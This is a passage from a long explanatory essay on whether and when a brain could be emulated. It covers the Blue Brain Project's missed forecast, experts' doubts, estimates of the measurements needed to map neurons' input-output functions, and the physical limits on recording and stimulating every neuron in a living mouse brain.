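Longer lists of proteins don't necessarily mean longer waits. The most abundant vesicle protein was a million times as common as the rarest, and some of the rare ones may have little effect on the signal. The list is also finite. In Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part One*, Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, puts the human brain's total at over 20,000 genes and more than 100,000 different proteins. A method that reveals differences between synapses can usually measure them too. The greater worry is that each newly discovered difference might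 change how a synapse responds, and researchers would then have to test it in living tissue before using it in a model.

### Markram's ten years

Sceptics often cite Markram's forecast, in a 2009 TED talk, that his team could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2019, Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* reported that he had not succeeded.

The Blue Brain Project, based at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, first simulated a single unit of cortex from a two-week-old rat, according to Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains*. Markram hoped to simulate larger brains using more "design rules", general principles that would let his team build circuits nobody had measured in full. He then led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which sought a billion euros over ten years.

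The science writer John Horgan was an early critic. In *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, published in Scientific American the year after the talk, he pointed out that Markram's simulation had no input from senses and no output to muscles, and that its activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. Horgan thought the underlying problem was that neuroscientists "don’t know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out".

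Blue Brain did produce working models. In 2015 it published what was then the largest simulated slice of the part of rat cortex that handles touch. Koch and his colleague Michael Buice called it an "impressive initial scaffold", and said that comparing its responses with those of real tissue would show whether it had enough detail. The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* describes a later model of a circuit in the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, with 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses. The model reproduced several independent experimental findings from both sleep and wakefulness, and other researchers can use it. The project's model of 4.2 million rat neurons had about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

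Much of the rest was infrastructure. The Blue Brain Project lists 14 achievements in *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, and the first concerns software for organising neuroscience data. When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, it had produced EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases and simulation tools, but had not simulated a human brain.

A lack of computing power doesn't explain the failure. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics processors have since run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with much simpler neurons, and they describe brain models as "severely data-constrained". Markram had hoped to fill the gaps in the data with rules and simulation instead of measuring everything, so his missed deadline is evidence against that shortcut, at least with the data available at the time. We can infer little from it about how long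 the measuring would take, because a failed ten-year forecast is equally compatible with a true answer of 30 years or 300.

### Recent doubts

In 2026 the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked six of its researchers whether anyone could transfer a mind to a computer. None of them said it would take centuries. The introduction to the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* says that mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and cites estimates of another 10 to 15 years for a mouse. Those estimates are two or three times as long as Schons's for the mouse, but far from Miller's guess.

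The researchers were less sure about what comes after the map. Jeffrey Brown, who works on wiring diagrams in Boyden's laboratory, said that the field has no list of all the circuits in the human brain and no agreement on what would count as "good enough". Davy Deng, from the same laboratory, said that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain, since the worm's diagram hasn't been enough to simulate its brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

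Ila Fiete, who studies neural computation, thought transferring a mind could be possible. She cited early studies that combine a connectome with knowledge of what a circuit does to infer what its individual neurons do. But nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do, so the method can't yet be used on them. Catherine Liang, a student in Fiete's laboratory, called the necessary level of detail an open question.

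Alan Jasanoff and Caitlin Lienkaemper were more sceptical, but largely about consciousness. Jasanoff doubted that a complete map would explain why people feel anything, and Lienkaemper noted that scientists don't agree on how to measure consciousness. Both objections could be right even if every neuron's input-output function were known. The six are also a rather narrow sample of opinion, because two belong to Boyden's laboratory and three to Fiete's.

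Writers for a general audience are more willing to discuss long delays. Bangor University's *When will I be able to upload my brain to a computer?* (2022) concludes that uploading probably won't be possible "for a good while, if ever", partly because even a complete copy of the wiring wouldn't explain the underlying mechanisms. An article in the Taipei Times (2019) accepts that working out the details might take centuries, but treats uploading as inevitable.

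### Never, not soon, or centuries

The biologist PZ Myers, who wrote the Freethought Blogs post, made the clearest argument for "never." He agreed with Miller about complexity but saw specificity as a further problem. Two people's brains have about the same number of parts, arranged in roughly the same way, and everything that makes them different people is in the details. Myers argued that to copy one person, a machine would have to capture the state of every molecule at a single instant and rebuild it almost perfectly, which runs into physical limits.

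A reader objected that the copy need only be as close to the original as a person waking up is to the one who fell asleep. Myers replied that the sleeper's brain is just as intricate as the waker's, so copying either would be equally hard. He allowed that a looser copy might be "approximately" the same person, but doubted that anyone could achieve even that. Whoever is right, the argument is about copying an individual. A generic brain model that predicts how neurons respond doesn't need the molecular details of one person's brain. Nor does input-output mapping require Koch's exhaustive search, which is also a task for "never".

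The number of parts in the brain supports only the claim that the tools won't mature soon, because improving tools are good at counting more parts. The psychologist Gary Marcus made this point in reply to Miller, writing that what matters is the ratio between complexity and progress. He expected brain uploads "within a century or two at most", so even his rebuttal of the sceptics allows a longer wait than Schons's latest date. Markram's failure and the growing lists of proteins are also reasons to distrust early dates, but they don't show that the tools will take centuries.

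Miller's argument about synapses is the best support for an estimate of centuries. If synapses that look alike respond differently, and keep changing how they respond, preserved tissue won't be enough. No existing instrument could measure every synapse in a living mammal, so there is no growth rate to extrapolate from. The timeline would depend on when someone invents one, which nobody can predict, so "centuries" would still be a guess.

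## How many measurements a complete map needs

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and at a given instant each one either delivers a spike or doesn't. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible patterns. An experimenter who had tried a new one every millisecond since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10²⁰ of them. A neuron's output also depends on earlier inputs, which makes the number of possible patterns even larger.

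Nobody could fill in a table of every input pattern for even one neuron, but a complete map doesn't always need such a table. With 1,000 inputs, the toy neuron from earlier would face just as many patterns, yet 1,000 weights, a leak and a threshold would define it completely. Because its inputs add up, an experimenter could find each weight by testing one input at a time. If the inputs in each pair could also strengthen or weaken each other's effects, there would be 499,500 more numbers to find. The total would return to 10³⁰¹ only if every group of inputs had its own separate effect.

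The number of measurements depends on how regular real neurons are. Researchers have to assume some regularity, fit a model with a manageable number of adjustable values, and check it on inputs they didn't use for fitting.

### Berger's random pulses

Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, took this approach with the hippocampus, a brain region that forms new long-term memories. He wanted to build a chip that could replace damaged tissue. Cavuoto and Grill (2004) wrote in *Neural-Silicon Hybrids Point to New Era in Technology* that his team stimulated live rat neurons with "every conceivable type of electrical input" and observed the output. By then the team had built circuits that modelled 100 neurons and was aiming for 10,000.

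In practice, Hsiao, Song and Berger (2013) used a random sample of inputs in *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output*. They kept slices of rat hippocampus alive in a dish and sent 1,200 equally strong electrical pulses into the fibres that carry signals into the region. The gaps between pulses varied randomly from 2 milliseconds to 5 seconds. At an average of two pulses a second, this took ten minutes. The random gaps produced many different histories, since a pulse could follow a long pause, a single recent pulse or a rapid burst.

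The team then fitted a Volterra series, a formula that builds up a response from the effects of past inputs:

y(n) = k₀ + Σ k₁(m) x(n − m) + ΣΣ k₂(m₁, m₂) x(n − m₁) x(n − m₂) + …

Here y(n) is the output at time n, and x(n − m) is the input m steps earlier. The first term, k₀, is the output when there is no input. The values of k₁ give the effect of each past pulse on its own, and the values of k₂ give the extra effect of each pair of pulses. Further terms would cover groups of three or more pulses.

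Even for pairs of pulses, the formula has about half a million values if the tissue's response depends on the last second, divided into milliseconds. That is far more than 1,200 responses could determine. The team therefore described the influence of past pulses as a mixture of a few standard smooth curves, called Laguerre functions. With three curves, for example, the formula has only 15 values.

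To test the method, the team used one model to predict the output of the whole pathway through the slice. They then ran a second model backwards to work out which pulses would make the last part of the pathway produce that output. When they delivered those pulses, the responses closely matched the intact pathway's.

This is good evidence that a short experiment can produce a useful fit. But each response was a signal summed over many cells, so the ten minutes yielded an input-output function for a pathway, not for any single neuron in it. Later versions predict the spikes of single neurons. According to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, the researchers cut the number of free parameters about tenfold without losing accuracy, and their model predicted hippocampal spikes in eight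 people with epilepsy. The models still cover only the neurons that the electrodes reach. The rat recordings in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* came from eight pairs of probes.

### A cortical neuron as a deep network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London avoided the limits of electrodes by using a simulated neuron, whose every input they could control. It was a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with a dozen kinds of ion channel. They sent it random input equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second, and it fired about once a second in response.

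They then trained deep neural networks, which pass signals through successive layers of simple units, to predict from the input spikes whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond. They first tried this on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 inputs. A network with one hidden unit was enough, after training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity. It used the previous 80 milliseconds of input, so it needed 8,000 weights, one for each input at each millisecond. A table covering the same period would have had about 10²⁴⁰⁸ entries.

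The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. The team got a good fit only with seven layers of 128 units each. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, this network scored the one with the spike higher 99 percent of the time. That figure makes the network seem more accurate than it is, because spikes are rare. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without one, or about two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these may have been predictions of real spikes that were off by a millisecond, which this measure counts as errors.

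Most of the depth was due to NMDA receptors, which pass more current when neighbouring synapses have already raised the voltage. When the team removed them from the simulated neuron, a single layer of 128 units was equally accurate. The depth needed also depends on how exact the prediction has to be. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* contrasts this work with earlier studies that predicted only a neuron's average firing rate, one of the best known of which, from 2003, used two layers.

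Seven layers is an upper limit for this simulated neuron, since a smaller network might work if training could find it. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. Human neurons may need more, because in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested predicted a model of a human neuron less accurately than a model of a rat neuron.

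In a smaller experiment, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on random inputs to a single branch with nine synapses. They then tested it on patterns that random inputs would almost never produce, activating the nine synapses one after another at regular intervals, in various orders. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulated values.

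All of these targets were computer models, so the results show only that a complicated neuron, as modellers currently describe it, is regular enough for a compact fit. They don't cover anything the modellers left out, such as Miller's changing synapses. An experimenter also can't use them to estimate how long it would take to fit a living neuron, because nobody can control 10,000 of its synapses separately, to the millisecond.

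### Counting tests for a whole brain

A simpler question about a network is how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, which makes 140,000 × 140,000, or about 19.6 billion, pairs to test, counting each direction separately because the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A. If each test needed only one trial lasting one second, testing the pairs one by one would take about 620 years.

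Most of those tests would be pointless, because only about 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse. This weakens the apparent case for centuries, since testing the 1.96 million connected pairs would take about 23 days. The percentage is approximate, but the total has an upper limit, because connected pairs can't outnumber synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports 50 million synapses in a fly, so one test for each would take about 19 months.

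Nobody can yet record every neuron in an adult fly at once. An experimenter who could wouldn't need to test pairs separately, because stimulating one neuron would show its effects on all the others. At one second per test, stimulating each of the fly's 140,000 neurons would take about 39 hours.

| Tests, at one second each | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ordered pair, one by one | 620 years | about 155 million years | about 230 trillion years |
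| Each neuron once, recording all the others | 39 hours | 2.2 years | 2,700 years |

The time needed to test pairs of neurons grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the time needed to stimulate each neuron once grows in proportion to that number. Even the faster method is far too slow for a human brain unless many stimulations run in parallel. Finishing in ten years would require stimulating about 270 neurons at a time and separating their effects afterwards. This separation is straightforward if the effects add together and each neuron receives its own random sequence of stimulation, but it is harder if the effects interact.

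### Repeats, combinations and changing states

One trial per neuron is too few because a single synapse usually has a small effect, and the receiving neuron's voltage fluctuates for other reasons. Averaging reduces these fluctuations in proportion to the square root of the number of trials. If an effect is a tenth as large as the fluctuations, it takes 900 trials to reduce the uncertainty to a third of the effect. The fly map would then take four years instead of 39 hours, and the mouse map 2,000 years instead of 2.2. If a tenth of a second per test were enough, all these times would fall tenfold, though slow effects from one test would run into the next.

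Testing combinations of neurons takes more measurements. Boyden's estimate of 10²⁵ experiments, for sequences of five neurons in a network of 100,000, allows the five to come from anywhere in the network. But a neuron responds only to the inputs that reach it. If each neuron had 14 inputs, or 0.01 percent of a fly's neurons, each would have 240,240 possible sequences of five, or about 24 billion for the whole network. Testing them all at one a second would still take 760 years, but would require about 400 trillion times fewer tests than Boyden's estimate.

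Testing only pairs of inputs takes far less time. Fourteen inputs make 91 pairs, so testing every such pair in a fly once would take about five months. However, 14 is an average, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of inputs. A mammalian neuron with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, which would take nearly six days to test. Testing different delays between the two spikes would multiply these times by the number of delays.

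The brain's state is the last factor that multiplies the number of measurements. Neuromodulators change how neurons respond, so experimenters would have to repeat at least some tests in animals that are asleep, awake, hungry or afraid. Testing in ten states would turn the four years of repeated tests on a fly into 40. Laboratories can share that work, since flies are cheap, but they would then be combining measurements from different animals. The tests might also change the synapses, so experimenters would be measuring the effects of earlier stimulation.

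These multipliers are the best support for the claim that optimists understate the task. They don't make it as large as Koch's figure of ten million years, which assumes every grouping of parts is worth testing. The work they add depends mainly on how many tests a good model makes unnecessary.

### The effectome proposal

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing the number of tests by using the wiring diagram as a starting guess. Experimenters would use optogenetics to stimulate chosen neurons with lasers in a random pattern and record how other neurons respond.

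The random pattern corrects for unseen neurons, which can make recordings misleading. Suppose a laser aimed at neuron X raises its activity by 4 units on average, and neuron Y's activity then rises by 1 unit. Each unit of activity in X therefore adds 0.25 units to Y on average. An unseen neuron may be driving both X and Y, but it is equally active on average whether the laser is on or off, so its influence cancels out. Statisticians call the laser an instrumental variable. The method works only if the light affects Y solely through X.

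In principle this could measure every effect in the brain, but it would take too much data. The team simulated a fly brain with 121,327 neurons, stimulated one and estimated its effect on all the others. Nearly all the true effects were zero, but noise made many of the estimates slightly larger or smaller than zero. These small errors made up most of the total error.

The team therefore started with a guess for each pair of neurons. For connected neurons, they based the guess on the number and sign of the synapses, as in *The cyborg fly*. For unconnected neurons, they guessed zero and treated that as nearly certain. Enough data could still correct a wrong guess. In the longest simulated experiments, the estimates that used starting guesses accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the true effects, while the estimates without them were still too noisy to account for any.

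This depends on sparsity, the assumption that neurons without a synapse between them rarely affect each other directly. Neuromodulators are an exception, and the simulated method wouldn't detect their slow effects because it covered only one millisecond ahead. The simulation also favoured the starting guesses, because the team created the "true" effects by adding errors to the same wiring diagram. Pospisil and colleagues acknowledge that real effects might be only weakly related to synapse counts. If so, a laboratory would need more data than the simulation suggests.

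They also used the diagram to decide which neurons to test first. They treated the brain as a system in which activity at one moment, multiplied by a table of connection strengths, gives the activity at the next. Some patterns of activity persist much longer than others. On average, about 50 neurons accounted for most of each of the ten most persistent patterns, and about 500 for each of the next 90. An experimenter could start with these small groups instead of the whole brain. But persistence declined slowly down the list, with the thousandth pattern still about a tenth as strong as the first, so testing a few groups would leave much of the brain's activity unexplained.

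The resulting effectome would be an incomplete input-output map. It gives the effect of a small nudge while the brain is in a particular state, and assumes that the effects of nudges add up. In a more realistic simulation with spiking neurons, the true effects changed with the neurons' voltages. The method could be repeated in one state after another, but it would still miss what happens when several strong inputs arrive together, as with Beniaguev's NMDA receptors.

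Sparsity alone won't make the number of measurements manageable in the mouse. If each neuron had 4,000 partners, only 0.006 percent of all pairs would be connected, an even smaller share than in the fly, but that would still leave about 280 billion effects to estimate, compared with about 2 million in the fly. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain to start from, either.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

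Even plentiful data may not lead to a single answer. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this with a model of a small lobster circuit that controls stomach movements. The circuit's neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order of three phases. The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from no effect to practically fixing the receiving neuron's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

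About 20 percent produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, every feature fell within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Even circuits whose rhythms matched within 10 percent on all 15 features could differ widely in their neurons and synapse strengths.

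The model was simplified, and real lobsters might not use all the solutions it allows. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. But Prinz and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from living tissue, in which the density of ion channels in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. They also suggested that a circuit has to work under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some solutions. In later simulations, circuits that also responded correctly to dopamine still differed widely.

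This can help someone who wants only inputs and outputs. Berger's chip has to deliver the right signals to the next region, but it doesn't have to produce them the way the hippocampus does. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, rats with damage to the connection between two parts of the hippocampus succeeded at a memory task more than 90 percent of the time with the chip and less than 50 percent without it. Similarly, any of the 452,516 lobster circuits would do for someone who wanted only the normal rhythm.

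The differences matter once conditions change. Suppose a signal passes from neuron A to B to C, and each synapse multiplies it by some factor. The factors are 2 and then 8 in one animal, and 8 and then 2 in another. Both circuits turn a signal of 1 into 16, so nobody could tell them apart by stimulating A and recording C. But if a drug raises the first synapse's factor by 1, the first animal's output becomes 24 and the second's becomes 18. A model fitted only to the original outputs could predict either result.

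Combining data from different animals causes a related problem. Averaging the two circuits gives two synapses that each multiply by 5, so the averaged circuit turns an input of 1 into an output of 25, which is wrong for both animals. An effectome pieced together from many flies could have this fault, and so could the "species average" that the Brain Preservation Foundation suggested for parts of an emulation.

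Recording B as well as C solves the problem in this example because it reveals each synapse's effect. A map of every neuron's input-output function would also distinguish most of the lobster circuits. It wouldn't reveal which mixture of ion channels produced each function, but that wouldn't matter as long as the experimenter had tested the neurons in all the conditions the model must handle. Measuring each neuron therefore leaves less ambiguity than fitting a detailed model to a circuit's overall behaviour, but it would take 2,700 years for a human brain.

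In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose measuring components instead. They agree that many settings can explain the same activity, and that more data alone won't decide between them. They would test samples of synapses and nerve branches and, as in Boyden's programme, predict the rest from structure and molecules. They estimate this would probably require measurements across hundreds of kinds and states of synapse, as well as types and states of cell, with several perturbations for each. The number of measurements in living tissue would then depend on how many kinds of component a brain has, so a human brain would need a thousand times as many as a mouse brain only if it had a thousand times as many kinds.

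## Recording and stimulating every neuron in a living brain

The estimate of 2.2 years for a mouse assumed that an experimenter could stimulate any neuron and record all the others. Nobody can currently do either. The largest recordings of a mouse's brain cover about one neuron in seventy and are too slow to separate spikes. Recordings that can separate spikes cover a few thousand neurons at most.

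Smaller animals are easier, but Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no method had captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike resolution. Slower recordings had reached about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons.

### Electrodes

When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage of the surrounding fluid by a thousandth of a volt or less, which a nearby electrode can detect. Neuropixels, a widely used probe, is a silicon needle with recording contacts packed along its length. One needle can record hundreds of neurons across several brain regions, and several needles in one mouse can record a few thousand. The recordings show when each neuron fired to within a millisecond.

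Each contact may pick up spikes from more than one neuron, so software has to assign every spike to a cell, a step called spike sorting. The software uses small differences in spike shape and, where contacts are close together, which contact detected the spike most strongly. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) describes recordings from a patch of retina in which spike sorting worked for nearly all of the 200 to 300 output cells, with roughly one contact per cell.

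The total number of neurons in a large probe dataset can far exceed the number recorded at once. One Allen Institute dataset contains more than 200,000 units (sets of spikes that the software assigned to one cell) from 81 mice, but each experiment recorded a few thousand neurons at most. To find a neuron's input-output function, an experimenter needs to record its inputs and output at the same time. If a neuron had 1,000 inputs from cells scattered evenly across a mouse's brain, a recording of 3,500 neurons would include none of those cells 19 times out of 20. Neighbouring neurons connect more often than this assumes, but the recording would still miss most of the inputs.

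An electrode also reveals little about the cell it records, such as its shape or the molecules in it. This makes it harder to match recorded neurons to a map of the same tissue.

### Calcium imaging

Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Experimenters alter the animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. The calcium level can rise within a millisecond but takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall, and the protein also reacts slowly, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

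In 2024 Manley and colleagues filmed about a million neurons in mouse cortex at two frames a second. Studies of the energy budget of rodent cortex assume that neurons there fire about four times a second on average, which would be about twice between frames.

All of the million neurons were in the cortex, at the top of the brain. The mouse's neocortex has about 8.6 million neurons, whereas the cerebellum, at the back, has about 52 million. Even a complete recording of the neocortex would leave out almost nine-tenths of the brain's neurons.

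Filming fewer neurons allows a higher frame rate. The MICrONS consortium filmed its 75,000 neurons six to ten times a second. In both experiments a clamp held the mouse's head still. Mice can also carry a microscope as they move around, but one such microscope, weighing just under 3 grams, films only about 1,000 neurons at once. Testing a brain model on fighting, courtship or nest-building requires recordings from freely moving animals, because data from clamped animals contain no examples of these behaviors.

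### Voltage imaging

In principle, voltage imaging can show every spike, but collecting enough light is difficult. Spikes are so brief that the camera has to take hundreds of frames a second, and each frame collects few photons.

Suppose 20,000 photons a second reach the camera from one neuron. At 2 frames a second, each frame contains 10,000 photons, with a random variation of about 100, or 1 percent. At 400 frames a second, each frame contains 50 photons, with a variation of about 7, or 14 percent. A 5 percent change in brightness would be obvious in a single frame at the slower rate but smaller than the noise at the faster one. A stronger laser would yield more photons, but it would also bleach the glowing proteins and warm the tissue.

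In 2024, Bai and colleagues recorded more than 300 spiking neurons in mouse cortex at 400 frames a second for over 20 minutes. Larval zebrafish are easier to film because they are transparent. In 2023, Wang and colleagues filmed 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second, although they presented data from only one fish.

The table compares the main recordings. The figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the probes' sampling rate, which is from Marblestone and colleagues.

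| Animal and method | Neurons at once | Share of neurons | Samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, silicon probes | up to a few thousand | about 0.005% | 10,000 or more |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | about 1 million | about 1.4% | 2 |
| Mouse, voltage imaging | over 300 | about 0.0004% | 400 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | about 80,000 | about 80% | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 | 25 to 33% | over 200 |
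| Worm, calcium imaging | about 150 | about 50% | 1.7 |

Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 1,000 times a second would produce 70 billion measurements a second. The calcium recording of a million neurons produced 2 million a second, which is 35,000 times fewer. Closing the gap requires recording more neurons and sampling each one more often, but so far, increasing one has usually reduced the other.

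The fruit fly is missing from the table, although its brain is half the size of the larval fish's. Air-filled breathing tubes and fat deposits obstruct the light used for imaging. One kind of microscope can image the fly's whole brain about 200 times a second, but it can't distinguish individual cells.

None of these methods records neuromodulators, so even a recording of every spike would miss some of each neuron's inputs. In mice, researchers have glowing sensors for a few neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, and for several neuropeptides (small signalling proteins). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mass spectrometry has found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

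### Stimulating chosen neurons

In optogenetics, experimenters give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, often a channel that lets charged particles through the membrane. Ordinary light affects every neuron in its path that has the protein, so they must restrict the gene to certain cells or accept that a whole region will respond.

Two-photon optogenetics is more selective. It uses infrared light, which passes through tissue more easily, and the protein responds only if it absorbs two photons at almost the same instant. This happens only at the laser's focus, so the experimenter can target a spot about the size of one cell. Three-photon excitation can reach about 1 to 1.3 millimetres into the brain, deep enough for layer 5 of the mouse cortex.

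A sphere with the volume of a mouse's brain would be only about 9 millimetres across, and its outer 1.3 millimetres would hold about 60 percent of its volume. An experimenter would have to shine light in from every side to reach all of that, and the other 40 percent would still be out of range. Researchers have replaced the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass and could still film through it 11 weeks later, but the underside of the brain rests on the base of the skull, where a microscope can't easily reach it.

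Experimenters also need to record the response while they stimulate, so the light that drives the neurons and the light that reads the glowing sensors mustn't interfere with each other. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues avoided this interference in a worm bred to have both the light-driven protein and the sensor in every neuron. The same year, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head while filming the others, and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all the ordered pairs in the animal. This is the closest experiment so far to the exhaustive stimulation that the earlier estimates assumed.

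In larval zebrafish, experimenters still find it hard to stimulate single neurons reliably and usually target regions instead. Fish can see the light of one-photon stimulation, which adds an unwanted input. They can't see infrared light, but their eyes absorb it, and the exposure can kill them.

In many optogenetic studies of mice, researchers switch a whole population of neurons on or off to find out what it contributes to sleep, feeding or aggression. Input-output mapping requires controlling the individual neurons that send input to a chosen cell, some of which may be deep in the brain or far from that cell.

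### Scattered light and heat

Marblestone and colleagues worked out what would stop each recording method from covering a whole mouse brain. The group included Boyden, Church and Körding, so these are not objections from opponents of brain mapping. Their target was to sample every neuron 1,000 times a second without warming the brain by more than 2 degrees Celsius or displacing more than 1 percent of its volume. They described their estimates as first approximations.

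Visible and near-infrared light travels an average of about 25 to 200 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) through brain tissue before it changes direction, a distance called the scattering length. If the scattering length is 100 micrometres, 37 percent of the light travels 100 micrometres without scattering, and only one part in 22,000 travels a millimetre without scattering. A camera outside the brain can't show which neuron the scattered light came from, so ordinary fluorescence imaging with visible light works only to a depth of a few hundred micrometres.

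Two-photon imaging avoids part of this problem. Only the neuron at the focus glows, so any light that reaches the detector must have come from that neuron, however indirect its path. Experimenters have used it to image more than a millimetre deep.

The drawback is heat. Blood cools the brain, and it removes more heat the warmer the tissue becomes. In a mouse's half-gram brain, a rise of 2 degrees corresponds to about 40 milliwatts of added power. Two-photon imaging needs at least one intense laser pulse per neuron per frame, and a pulse delivers about 0.1 nanojoules (billionths of a joule). Marblestone and colleagues rounded the number of neurons up to 100 million, which gives:

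100,000,000 neurons × 1,000 frames a second × 0.1 nanojoules = 10 watts

This is 250 times the limit. At 2 frames a second, the minimum would be only 20 milliwatts, so heat is mainly an obstacle to recording spikes. Heat could still be a problem at the lower speed, because one cited experiment used 12 pulses per spot instead of one.

The true limit may be higher than 40 milliwatts, since the estimate ignores some of the ways a brain loses heat. The brain also takes two or three minutes to warm up, so a short recording could use more power. But the 2-degree limit is meant only to prevent damage. Changes of 1 to 10 degrees can speed up ion channels and alter the electrical properties of the membrane, so a recording that does no damage might still change the activity it is meant to measure.

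Better magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners wouldn't solve the problem either. They detect signals from water, and a water molecule drifts about 37 micrometres in the tenth of a second that a measurement takes, which is farther than the roughly 22 micrometres between neurons in mouse cortex.

### Wires, power and data

Electrodes produce little heat in the brain as long as the amplifiers stay outside the skull. The number of contacts a mouse brain would need depends on how far each contact reaches and how many neurons the software can tell apart.

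The signal from a spike falls to about 37 percent of its strength every 28 micrometres. Right next to the neuron, it is at most about 100 times as strong as the noise, so it falls to the level of the noise by about 130 micrometres. If each electrode contact could record from that far away, about 130,000 contacts would cover a mouse's brain, but each would pick up signals from some 800 neurons.

No software could separate that many. The voltage at the contact would have to carry 400,000 bits a second to report the firing of just the more distant 400, millisecond by millisecond, and Marblestone and colleagues calculate that it can carry about 40,000. Compression could bring the requirement down to 20,000, but only if the spikes formed something close to an ideal code. The problem is easier to see from how often spikes overlap. A neuron that fires five times a second, for 2 milliseconds each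 time, is active 1 percent of the time. With 100 such neurons in range, on average one is firing at any moment, so their spikes often overlap.

Assuming a rough upper limit of 100 neurons per contact, recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take at least 750,000 contacts. Simulations suggested that 2013 software could separate 5 to 10 neurons per contact. At 10 neurons per contact, a mouse brain would need 7.5 million contacts.

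A wire from each contact has to reach the surface of the brain, about 4 millimetres away on average. If the wires can take up 1 percent of the brain's volume, 750,000 wires could each be about 1.3 micrometres thick, and 7.5 million could each be about 0.4. Manufacturers can already make structures that fine, and Marblestone and colleagues concluded that volume alone probably wouldn't prevent a complete electrical recording.

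It is much less clear how anyone would insert the wires. Very thin wires buckle when pushed, and scar tissue can form around them. Dense implants could also cut off the blood supply or sever long connections between regions. The largest implant the paper cites, with 704 electrodes in a monkey, displaced less than 0.01 percent of the brain, so the 1 percent figure was a guess about what an animal could tolerate.

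Wireless devices would need power inside the brain. Amplifying a spike well enough to digitise it takes at least 60 nanowatts per contact, or about 450 milliwatts for 7.5 million contacts. That is more than ten times the heat limit, and real amplifiers draw six to ten times the minimum. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. Physics allows much larger gains, but improvements in chip efficiency had slowed by then, and they thought that lowering the voltage of existing designs would reduce power use by a factor of ten at most. Waiting for better chips therefore may not be enough.

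The devices would also have to send the data out. One bit per neuron per millisecond is 75 billion bits a second for a mouse, which the paper rounds up to 100 billion. Compression could reduce this, because most milliseconds contain no spike. The information in a neuron's activity, in bits a second, is roughly:

H = −1,000 × [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Here p is the chance of a spike in a given millisecond. For a neuron that fires five times a second, p is 0.005 and H is about 45 bits a second, so the raw signal of 1,000 bits a second is about 20 times larger than it needs to be. But sending the full shape of the spikes could take 100 times more data than sending one bit per millisecond.

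Radio can't carry this much data out of a brain. The power a transmitter needs rises extremely fast when the data rate is high compared with the bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses. By the paper's formula, sending 100 billion bits a second over a bandwidth of 3 gigahertz takes at least 0.14 watts, even if the tissue absorbs nothing. Halving the bandwidth to 1.5 gigahertz raises that minimum to 750 million watts. Higher frequencies provide more bandwidth, but tissue absorbs them more strongly. Using many transmitters doesn't help, because they have to be about a wavelength apart to work independently. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, several times the width of a mouse's brain.

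### Changing the light or the tissue

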